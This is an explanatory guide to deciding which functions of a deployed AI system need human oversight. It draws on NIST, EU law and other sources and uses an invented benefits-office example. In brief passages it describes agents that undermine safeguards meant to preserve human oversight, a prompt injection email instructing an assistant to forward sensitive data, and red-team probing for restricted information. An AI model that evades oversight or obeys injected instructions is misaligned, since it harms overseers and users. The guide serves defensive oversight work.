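# Deciding which features and capabilities of an AI system need human oversight

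## What human oversight means and where this task comes from

An organisation that uses an AI system has to decide which of the system's actions a person should approve, watch or check afterwards, and which can run unsupervised. For example, a benefits office might use a system that reads payslips and can suspend payments. Misreading a payslip that a clerk will look at again anyway wastes a few minutes, but wrongly suspending a payment may leave a family without rent money for weeks. The office could have a person oversee both tasks, neither, or only the suspensions, and someone there has to choose and be able to give reasons.

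Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and prevent, correct or stop what it does. Deciding what needs oversight falls mostly to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The deployer has to decide separately for each function, meaning one thing the system does in the deployment, such as reading a payslip or suspending a payment. A single decision for the whole system would either tie up staff checking payslips or leave payment suspensions without oversight.

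### What NIST asks for

The best-known statement of the task goes back to the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide for organisations that build or use AI, published by the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four parts, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each with numbered outcomes, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for reaching them. Under outcome MAP 3.5, an organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. *Map*, the Playbook chapter on that part, suggests that the organisation first "identify and document AI systems' features and capabilities that require human oversight". It should do so in relation to the system's operational and societal contexts, the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the risks already identified under MAP 1.

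A feature is something the maker built in and advertises, while a capability is anything the system can do, whether or not the deployer intends to use it. An office that buys a system to summarise letters may find that it can also write replies and, once connected to the email server, send them. NIST advises organisations to review such "off-label" uses. It also points out that risks are easier to manage when a system's scope is narrow, as with a chatbot that gives templated replies along a set path rather than an open-ended one on the public internet.

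Operational context means who uses the system, on whom, for what decision, at what volume and speed, and under which rules. Societal context covers the people and groups outside the organisation who live with the results, and the norms they hold. Context can matter more than technical sophistication. In a guide for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, points out that a simple rules-based program with authority to start transactions could be a greater risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

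The trustworthiness characteristics are seven properties, including safety and fairness, that NIST uses to describe a trustworthy system. They direct the organisation to look for problems other than overall inaccuracy. For example, a function may read payslips well on average but badly for one group of workers. Finally, the action refers to MAP 1 because the deployer needs the results of that earlier work to relate the features to. By this point, the organisation should have written down the system's purpose, users, setting and possible harms, and how much risk it is willing to accept.

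NIST does not explain how to use these considerations to decide whether a function needs human oversight. It gives no scale for rating a function and no threshold above which a person must step in. The closest it comes to a method is in *Govern*, the Playbook chapter on policies and responsibilities, which describes a typical risk score as impact multiplied by likelihood, or some qualitative combination of the two. Organisations choose their own scale for the score, such as red-amber-green. Under MAP 1.5, NIST also advises them to set levels of risk tolerance and to allocate "the appropriate oversight resources to each level", but it leaves them to decide how much is appropriate. It leaves these choices open because it wrote the framework for every sector and every use, and a threshold that suited a hospital would be of little help to a mail-order firm.

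NIST says more about the people who do the overseeing. Under MAP 3.5 and GOVERN 3.2, which covers roles and responsibilities, it advises organisations to distinguish the people who oversee a system from those who use it or interact with it. In the benefits office, a caseworker who relies on the system's payslip figures is a user. An overseer would track how often those figures are wrong and have the authority to switch the function off. In a small office one employee may do both jobs, but the jobs conflict, because a caseworker with a queue to clear has a strong reason to accept the figures without checking them. NIST suggests proficiency standards and training for both roles, and suggests that organisations record what level of human involvement is appropriate where AI contributes to a decision.

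NIST also wants evidence that the oversight works. It calls evaluating oversight procedures before deployment "of vital importance" for critical systems, high-stakes settings and high-risk systems. The tests should resemble real conditions, and an organisation that changes its oversight extensively should test again. This approach allows for the possibility that a reviewer won't do the job well. NIST's reading list under MAP 3.5 opens with Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, so the agency did not take the value of oversight for granted.

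### The standing of the framework

The framework is voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as apply to them. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) adds that the actions are not a checklist, nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. A deployer in the EU is also subject to binding law, chiefly the EU AI Act.

NIST is also revising the framework, but as of early October 2026, version 1.0 is still current. The agency's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, offers 1.0 for download beside a notice of the revision. NIST's pages list no version 2.0, although some summary websites have announced one. The agency plans to update the Playbook after the framework.

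It is only partly clear how much the framework will change. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that nine trade associations wrote to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, in February 2026 about the "targeted modifications" they expected, and asked it to preserve the core structure. MAP 3.5 contains none of the three topics the White House listed. GOVERN 3.2 is more likely to be affected, because its category's title begins with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. That title will probably change, and the numbering may change with it, but the advice to separate overseers from users has no obvious connection to any of the three topics.

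ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The OCC's guide accordingly uses "SI" throughout for the technologies that agencies used to call AI, together with their promise and potential. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's long-standing topic page on AI under a new title. NIST last edited the page on 30 September 2026, and it still lists the risk framework under the old name.

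### Oversight and control, provider and deployer

Oversight and control are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. A control is a measure that keeps the system from doing something, such as a payment limit in the software or an account that can read the benefits register but not change it. Controls work whether or not anybody is watching, whereas oversight needs a person who watches, understands what is going on and can step in. The OCC makes a similar distinction in its guide for examiners, where "Control" covers measures that may prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions and "Oversight" covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use. It lists human review arrangements under both headings, which makes sense because a rule that blocks a payment until a clerk accepts it is a control that depends on the clerk's judgement.

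The distinction can save a deployer work. If the benefits office gives its system no permission to suspend payments, nobody has to watch the system for wrongful suspensions. But a control stops only what its designer foresaw. For example, a payment limit of 500 euros (an invented figure) lets through every mistaken payment of 499. Some systems can also get round their controls. ExecutiveGov describes voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies on AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions over several steps, using tools such as email or a database. The guidance is for developers of the most advanced models and covers incidents in training and evaluation in which agents, without instruction, undermine safeguards "meant to bound a task or preserve human oversight". It recommends, among other steps, confirming that containment holds before the agents resume work.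 Oversight therefore depends partly on controls, because a person who must stop the system needs a stop mechanism that the system cannot disable.

That mechanism usually comes from another organisation, the provider, which develops an AI system or commissions one and supplies it under its own name. (A public body that builds a tool for its own staff may be both provider and deployer.) The provider knows how it trained and tested the system, and it decides which logs, warnings and off switches exist. The deployer knows the people the system affects, the daily volume of cases and which of its staff have time to look at them. NIST observes that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the rest, and this applies to providers and deployers.

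So the deployer has to ask the provider for information about the system. In MAP 3.5, NIST advises checking that the documents supplied with a model explain how it works in terms overseers can interpret and act on. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it advises treating a third party that hampers risk-mapping as a sign of increased risk. But even with good documents, the provider cannot decide for the benefits office which functions need human oversight, because it does not know how a suspended payment affects claimants or how many suspensions one clerk would have to read in a morning.

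### In, on and out of the loop

Practitioners commonly describe how closely people are involved in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. With a human in the loop, an output takes effect only after a person accepts it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews a case before or while the system acts, although people may check a sample later.

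The OCC used AI to help prepare its own guide and kept a human in the loop, who then reviewed, edited and approved it. NIST describes the same range under MAP 3.4 without using the three phrases. A system may decide autonomously, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion.

The phrases are convenient but imprecise. A clerk counts as in the loop whether they have five seconds or twenty minutes for each case. The phrases also make it easy to label a whole system, when the same system may need a human in the loop for suspensions but not for payslips. A deployer needs finer levels of oversight than these three, set separately for each function.

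Having a person check every output of an AI system takes a lot of work and is less safe than it sounds. Suppose a system produces 2,000 outputs a day and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes 100 hours, or the full working day of more than thirteen people. If 2% of the outputs are wrong, reviewers will read 49 correct ones for every mistake. Their attention fades, and they start accepting the system's output with too little scrutiny, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The organisation may end up paying them to approve outputs they have barely checked.

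Without reviewers, the 40 wrong outputs go out every day, about 10,000 in a year of 250 working days, and the organisation may hear of them only when people complain. NIST also says that any organisation has limited resources for managing risk and should direct them to the most material issues. For a single function, reviewing nothing or reviewing everything may still be right. Nobody needs to approve the sorting of incoming mail into folders if a misplaced letter turns up the next day, and an office that suspends six payments a week can have a person read every file.

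### The order of the steps

NIST leaves the order of work open, but the steps depend on one another. The deployer starts by listing what the system can do in its setting, because nobody can assign a reviewer to a function that is missing from the list. It then identifies the functions for which the law requires human oversight, since it has no choice about those. For the other functions, the deployer needs test results that show where the system goes wrong and some idea of how many of those errors a human reviewer would catch. It can then rate the risk of each function and set an oversight level. If that level calls for a person only in some cases, the deployer has to specify which cases and, for an AI agent, which actions need approval before the agent takes them. It then tests the arrangement with the people who will do the reviewing, records the result, and revises the arrangement when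 the system, the caseload or the law changes.

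## Listing what the system can do in its setting

One oversight level rarely suits a whole system. Dayos, a business-software company, replaced its IT ticketing software with an AI agent that handles every internal request. Its account is a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, now in version 1.5) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles password resets without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of that work every two weeks. The agent diagnoses failed connections between programs, but an engineer must approve the fix. It does not handle security settings.

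*Define Human Oversight Points*, a short online guide from AI Forum New Zealand, recommends defining oversight separately for each AI system. Even technically similar systems can differ in their uses, autonomy and effects. But the functions of one system can differ in the same ways, so a deployer that follows this advice still needs to decide on oversight for each function.

A list that treats each function separately can hide an error that starts in one function and causes harm in another that uses its output. The inventory therefore has to record where each function's output goes.

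### Describing the setting

The inventory starts with the setting. Under MAP 1.1, NIST suggests documenting the system's task, purpose and minimum functionality, its users and what they expect, and whether it will support human decisions or replace them. Anything the system can do beyond the minimum functionality is a candidate for removal later. NIST also recommends a team with a range of expertise. In a benefits office, the team might include a caseworker, an IT administrator, a lawyer and someone who handles complaints.

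The benefits office in this example is an invention, as are all its figures. It is in an EU country and pays a housing benefit that depends on income to 20,000 households. Households in work send in a payslip every month. The office has forty caseworkers, who together can spend 20 hours a day checking the system's work. It bought the system from a software company, the provider. The system has five functions:

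1. It answers general questions in a chat window on the office's website, about 300 a day.
2. It reads income from payslips, about 800 a day. Some 50 of these come with new claims, which a caseworker decides. The other 750 are from households that already receive the benefit, and their income figures go straight to function 3.
3. It lowers an award when a household's income has risen, about 60 times a day.
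4. It suspends payment when a household's documents are missing or contradict one another, about 10 times a day.
5. It reads incoming email, opens the sender's case file and replies, about 250 times a day.

As delivered, the system does all of this without asking anyone for approval.

### Breaking the work into functions

To find the functions, the office follows a real case from the first document to the last payment and notes each point where the system produces or changes something. Two steps need separate rows if mistakes in them would have different effects. For example, lowering an award and suspending payment both cost a household money, but a suspension stops the whole amount and takes effect sooner, so the office lists them separately instead of covering both with a brochure phrase such as "manages claims".

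For each function, the office first records what the system reads and where that material comes from. NIST advises documenting the system's dependencies on upstream data and other AI systems, and whether it feeds another system. It also matters who wrote the material, because the office's own staff maintain the benefit rules but anyone can send it an email.

The office then records what the function changes, such as a database entry, a payment or a message to someone outside the office, and whom it affects. NIST suggests asking who or what could be harmed, and when and how. It also recommends putting these questions to people outside the team, including the communities the system may affect. A claimant might point out that suspending a payment also affects their landlord.

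How quickly an output takes effect matters because a person can prevent harm only before then. A lower award takes effect with the household's next monthly payment, which may be weeks away. A suspension applies from that night's payment run, so a caseworker who looks at it the next morning may be too late.

Finally, the office asks whether anyone can undo the result. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends email to people outside the organisation. It also warns that a change may be hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, such as a contract. The office should distinguish between reversing an entry and reversing its consequences. A caseworker can lift a suspension in a minute, but that does not cancel the landlord's charge for late rent. The office can judge how serious each consequence is later, when it rates the risks.

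### Action-space and autonomy

The range of actions an agent can take is separate from how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. IMDA calls the first action-space and the second autonomy. An agent's action-space depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them, while its autonomy depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved.

The office describes the agent's action-space by listing which systems it can reach and what it can do in each. A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where an agent can run code or analyse data without affecting anything else. Internal systems, such as the benefits register, belong to the organisation, while external systems belong to others. In any of these, read access lets the agent retrieve information and write access lets it change something. Computer-use agents have a very wide action-space because they operate a computer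 and browser as a person would, rather than depending on specially built tools.

An agent has more autonomy when it is told to use its own judgement and makes its own plan than when it follows a detailed procedure that leaves it few choices. According to IMDA, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

A function can have a lot of autonomy but little power to change things, or the reverse. IMDA describes a software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot change any. Another agent can modify files and browse the web, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. In the benefits office, function 3 can write to the register but has almost no autonomy, because it applies a formula from the benefit rules. Function 5 decides which documents to open and what to tell the claimant.

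Read-only access is safer than write access, but a function that has it can still cause harm. IMDA counts access to external systems as a factor in both the impact and the likelihood of a failure. Data can leak through such a connection, and outsiders can use it to send the agent text with hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Function 5 faces both risks because it reads strangers' emails, has access to confidential files and can send messages out of the office.

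### Finding capabilities nobody planned to use

The list so far contains only what the office expects the system to do. Under MAP 2.3, NIST also advises organisations to check for capabilities "in excess of those that are planned for" and to revisit their earlier risk work when they find any.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project's community-written list of security risks, traces excessive agency to unneeded functions, unneeded permissions and too much autonomy. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a ready-made tool that can also delete them, or a tool from an early trial may stay connected after the team has moved on to a better one. In its announcement of the 2026 list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reports checking its experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury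 of Zenity, a security company that backs the project, puts excessive agency third, up from sixth in the 2025 list.

The provider's documents are the easiest place to start. NIST suggests reviewing test results, audit reports, contracts, terms of service and product roadmaps, which may reveal planned features. The office's IT administrator should then compare these documents with the system's permissions. In the example, the system's account on the benefits register can also change claimants' bank details, and its email tool can delete and forward messages, although nobody at the office had asked for either ability.

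Trial runs can uncover behaviour that a manual would not list. OMB's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), the White House budget office's guidance on how US agencies should buy AI, tells them to seek demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use where practicable. IMDA describes a trial close to the benefits office's own work, in which Google and several Singapore government bodies tested computer-use agents that helped citizens apply for social assistance. They tested whether the agent would leave out personal details irrelevant to the application. In what IMDA calls a significant number of cases, the agent included them. In its reasoning logs, it sometimes considered the details relevant or assumed that it had to use everything it had been given.

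A trial can also test the limits of the system's access. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, did this for the internal AI system of City Developments Limited, a property company. Knovel's testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and gradually steered the conversation towards information those users were not allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The benefits office could run a similar test by emailing the system as one claimant and asking about another's award.

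Interviews with end users, which NIST recommends, can reveal uses that neither the provider nor the managers intended. In the example, two caseworkers mention that they paste doctors' letters into the public chat window to get a quick summary. The office had listed that window as a source of general information and had not considered that it might receive medical records.

Even a thorough search will miss some of what a language model can do, because it can attempt almost any task that involves text. Its actions on other systems are easier to list, because each one needs a tool and a permission, which an administrator can check one by one. NIST says that an organisation may consider not deploying a system if mapping its risks is prohibitively difficult.

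### Narrowing the scope

The office can either oversee or remove each capability on the list. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email through a tool that can also send messages. An attacker could send an email that instructs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The developer could switch to a tool that only reads mail, or give the assistant read-only permission on the account. Alternatively, the user could review every draft and press "send". Either of the first two measures prevents the assistant from sending mail, so nobody has to check outgoing messages. User review works only as long as the user reads the drafts.

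It makes sense to narrow the system's scope before assigning reviewers. Under MAP 3.3, NIST suggests considering limits on where the system operates and how other applications might use its features, and involving legal and procurement staff in setting the scope. IMDA recommends enforcing such limits through access controls, which can block a tool entirely, instead of written instructions, which the model may not follow. The drug company MSD similarly restricts AI agents that come inside purchased software to working within that vendor's own product by default.

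Sometimes the best way to narrow the system's scope is to eliminate a task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from four other countries, advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, since this may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. If many claimants email only to ask when their next payment is due, the benefits office could print the date on its letters instead of having an agent reply.

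Narrowing what the system can do has a drawback, because a capability that could do harm may also save work. The benefits office removes the permission to change bank details and the ability to delete or forward email, none of which it needs. It also tells caseworkers to stop pasting letters into the chat window. It keeps all five functions for now because staff would otherwise have to do that work by hand. Those functions still need a decision about oversight.

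### Updates and advice

An inventory can go out of date without anyone at the office doing anything. For example, an update from the provider might switch on a feature that sorts incoming email by urgency, so that claimants near the bottom of the list wait longer for help. NIST advises reviewing vendors' release schedules and plans for managing changes. OMB goes further in a memo that asks US agencies to consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features. The memo does not apply to an office in the EU, but the office can ask for a notification clause in its contract. In the email example, the office would switch the sorting off until someone had assessed it and added it to the inventory.

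Deployers also tend to leave out functions that only give advice. Under MAP 3.4, NIST asks organisations to identify features that may affect other people's decisions. AI Forum New Zealand considers human oversight critical for generative tools even when they make no decisions. Whether an output is advisory in practice depends on what staff do with it. At Bank of Singapore, an AI system reads clients' income documents and drafts a memo on the source of their wealth. IMDA reports that people review the work after the system has assessed the documents, and that they also give final approval.

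At the benefits office, the system suggests an income figure for each new claim, and a caseworker is supposed to compare it with the payslip. In interviews, several caseworkers admit that they accept the figure without opening the payslip when the queue is long. In those cases the system's figure determines the award, and the inventory should record that.

### The completed inventory

The table shows the five functions after the office has removed unneeded permissions. The daily volumes and times are invented.

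| Function and daily volume | Reads | Changes | Affects | Effect follows | Can anyone undo it? | Access and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers general questions (300) | The question; published benefit rules | No records | Anyone who asks, including people who have not claimed | When the person acts on the answer | Rarely, as the office does not know who asked | Read-only, no case files; words its own answers |
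| 2. Reads income from payslips (800) | Payslips | Income figure in the register | Households in work | Within minutes for 750, which feed function 3; within days for 50 new claims | Yes, easily until the figure affects an award | Writes to one internal field; little autonomy |
| 3. Lowers an award (60) | Recorded income; current award | Award in the register | The whole household | With the next monthly payment | Yes, with back payment, but the household is short of money meanwhile | Writes to the internal register; follows a fixed formula |
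| 4. Suspends payment (10) | Case documents; deadlines | Payment status | The household; its landlord | From that night's payment run | Payment resumes within five working days; late-rent charges may remain | Writes to the internal payment system; judges whether documents conflict |
| 5. Reads email, opens the case file and replies (250) | Incoming email; the case file | Sends a reply; saves a copy to the file | The sender; anyone named in the file | Immediately | No, the office can only send a correction | Reads internal files, sends messages outside; chooses what to open and write |

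Function 1 changes no records, but its mistakes may be the hardest to discover. Someone who is wrongly told in the chat window that they earn too much may never apply, so the office will have no file to correct.

The rows for functions 2 and 3 have to be read together. Function 3 follows a fixed formula, so a wrong reduction will usually start with a wrong income figure. A caseworker who checks only the arithmetic would miss that error, so anyone reviewing a reduction also needs to see the payslip.

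Function 5 has one row because the agent moves from reading to replying without a pause, although the office may later require approval for only some of the agent's actions.

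## Where the law already requires a person

Before rating any risks, the benefits office should find out which functions on its list legally require human oversight, because a low risk score would not remove a legal duty.

Human involvement has a different effect under each of the two EU laws that matter most here. The AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose, so a system with a high-risk purpose usually stays high-risk no matter how many people review its work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, so the restriction doesn't apply if a person really takes part.

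### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Under *Article 6* of the EU's AI Act, some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, for which EU law requires an outside safety assessment. Medical devices and lifts can fall into this group. Other systems are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential public services.

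The benefits office's system falls under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list housing benefit as a form of such assistance. They also treat the amount of a benefit as part of eligibility, so point 5(a) covers a system that only sets the size of awards.

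Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose for which the provider intends it. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change that purpose, so a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to take part. The draft gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications with possible errors or signs of fraud for a case handler to assess. The system is still high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension even if the handler eventually clears the applicant.

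Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, an office that started using a general-purpose chatbot to decide claims could become responsible for the chatbot's technical documentation.

### The exception for minor tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) allows this for four kinds of work:

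- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, which deployers can check. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. The law firm Osborne Clarke's commentary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that many providers may expect too much of the exception.

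The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives several examples from benefits offices. A chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age is exempt if the handler reviews the information. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about the applicant's entitlement is high-risk, because its answers materially influence the decision. The Commission also exempts the translation of applications, and it exempts summaries of medical reports if the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

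The exemption for summaries depends on what the handler does, but the Commission's view is that human involvement does not affect classification. In the draft guidelines, the Commission tries to reconcile the two by accepting human involvement only as evidence that a task is minor. But the provider makes its assessment before the system goes on the market, when it cannot know whether handlers with long queues will open the reports. The deployer can check this once the system is in use, and if its staff read only the summaries, the case for the exemption is weak.

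The provider could not exempt the payslip reader by selling it as a separate module, even though the Act's preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as a narrow procedural task, which can be exempt. The European Commission treats several AI components as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and it extends this principle to the linked actions of AI agents. In the benefits office, most income figures go straight into the calculation that lowers awards. A component can stay outside the high-risk rules if it is separable and does not feed such decisions.

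The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Predicting from applicants' records who is likely to commit fraud is profiling, but sorting them by age is not necessarily. If the provider added such a fraud prediction to the office's system, it could not claim the exception, even if the prediction only changed the order in which caseworkers opened files.

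### A system that people can oversee

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It does not require a person to approve every output. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
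- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the benefits office, the provider might build a button that halts all suspensions and also specify that a caseworker must confirm each one. For payslip reading, an overseer who tracks the error rate and can switch the function off might be enough.

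Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification systems, which identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

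The two-person rule does not cover checking that someone is who they claim to be. The Commission's example is a border gate that compares a traveller's face with the image stored in their passport. A benefits office that used a similar comparison to let claimants log in would not need two employees to confirm each login.

### The deployer's duties

Providers make human oversight possible, but the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A trained caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reject the system's output arguably lacks the authority, and one who has thirty seconds for a file that takes ten minutes to read lacks the support.

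The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use. It may decide how to organise its staff, but only to carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions say that a caseworker must confirm every suspension, the office cannot check a weekly sample instead. The office should therefore read the instructions before setting any oversight levels, and preferably before signing the contract.

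Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. In practice, the benefits office therefore needs a way to pay people without the system. Deployers must also keep any system logs they control for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

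Public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system, and they may not use one that is missing from the EU database. *Obligations on deployers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. That assessment has to describe the human oversight measures, so the authority needs to settle them before it starts using the system.

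### Dates, guidelines and standards

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so organisations should not count on another extension if technical standards are late.

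A high-risk system already in use by the relevant date generally falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, Article 111 sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The benefits office's deadline therefore depends on when it put the system into service and how the provider updates it.

Some transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these duties in November 2026.

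The classification guidelines are still a draft. Consultation is open until 23 July 2026, and a final version is due before the high-risk duties apply. The guidelines are not binding, but Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects them to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. They do not specify how much oversight is enough. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on complying with the duties will follow.

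Technical standards may eventually provide more detail. An organisation that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-3, contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's standards catalogue entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will probably help providers more than deployers.

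The standard is still a draft. The British standards body BSI's entry for it, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a draft for comment dated 30 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, covering quality management, had appeared by then.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a draft whose public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. Following the guidance may help an organisation design its oversight but would not by itself create the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

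### Decisions that a computer makes alone

The GDPR already applies to ordinary software as well as AI. Article 22 prohibits, with exceptions, decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that cite entitlement to housing benefit as an example of a legal effect.

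A decision can be solely automated even if a clerk's name is on the letter. Under the same guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the computer's result without any real influence over it does not count as human involvement.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

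- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use health information or other especially sensitive data.

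A benefits office will usually need a law that authorises automated decisions, because it has no contract with claimants and people who depend on the money are hardly free to refuse consent. If a suitable law exists, Article 22 does not require anyone to approve the decision beforehand, although the law's safeguards may entitle the claimant to a human review afterwards.

In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the EU considered where the decision begins. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

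In December 2023, the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. If the calculation did not count as a decision, the court reasoned, people would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. The agency would not be making a decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

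The ruling matters beyond credit because many AI systems only make recommendations. A deployer cannot assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because a person completes the final step. But the court ruled on a score that predicted how someone would behave, and its reasoning applies less clearly to a plain fact such as last month's income. The wording of Article 22 may also change, since the Commission proposed amending it in November 2025, separately from the AI Omnibus, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on an exception.

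### How other laws define human involvement

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

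The UK rules on fully automated decisions are more permissive than Article 22. Organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. An organisation may therefore have less need to show that its reviewers were meaningfully involved, but it must have people available to deal with challenges.

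California's privacy regulator has written a more practical definition of human involvement. Its regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces people in making significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it.

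The Californian regulations apply to businesses, so they would not cover a government benefits office, even in California. But their definition is useful elsewhere because a manager can check whether staff meet it. For example, a caseworker who accepts the system's income figure without opening the payslip has not analysed the other relevant information. A California law of September 2026 also covers firing workers by AI alone, so an employer there needs to check that law as well as the privacy regulations before automating a dismissal.

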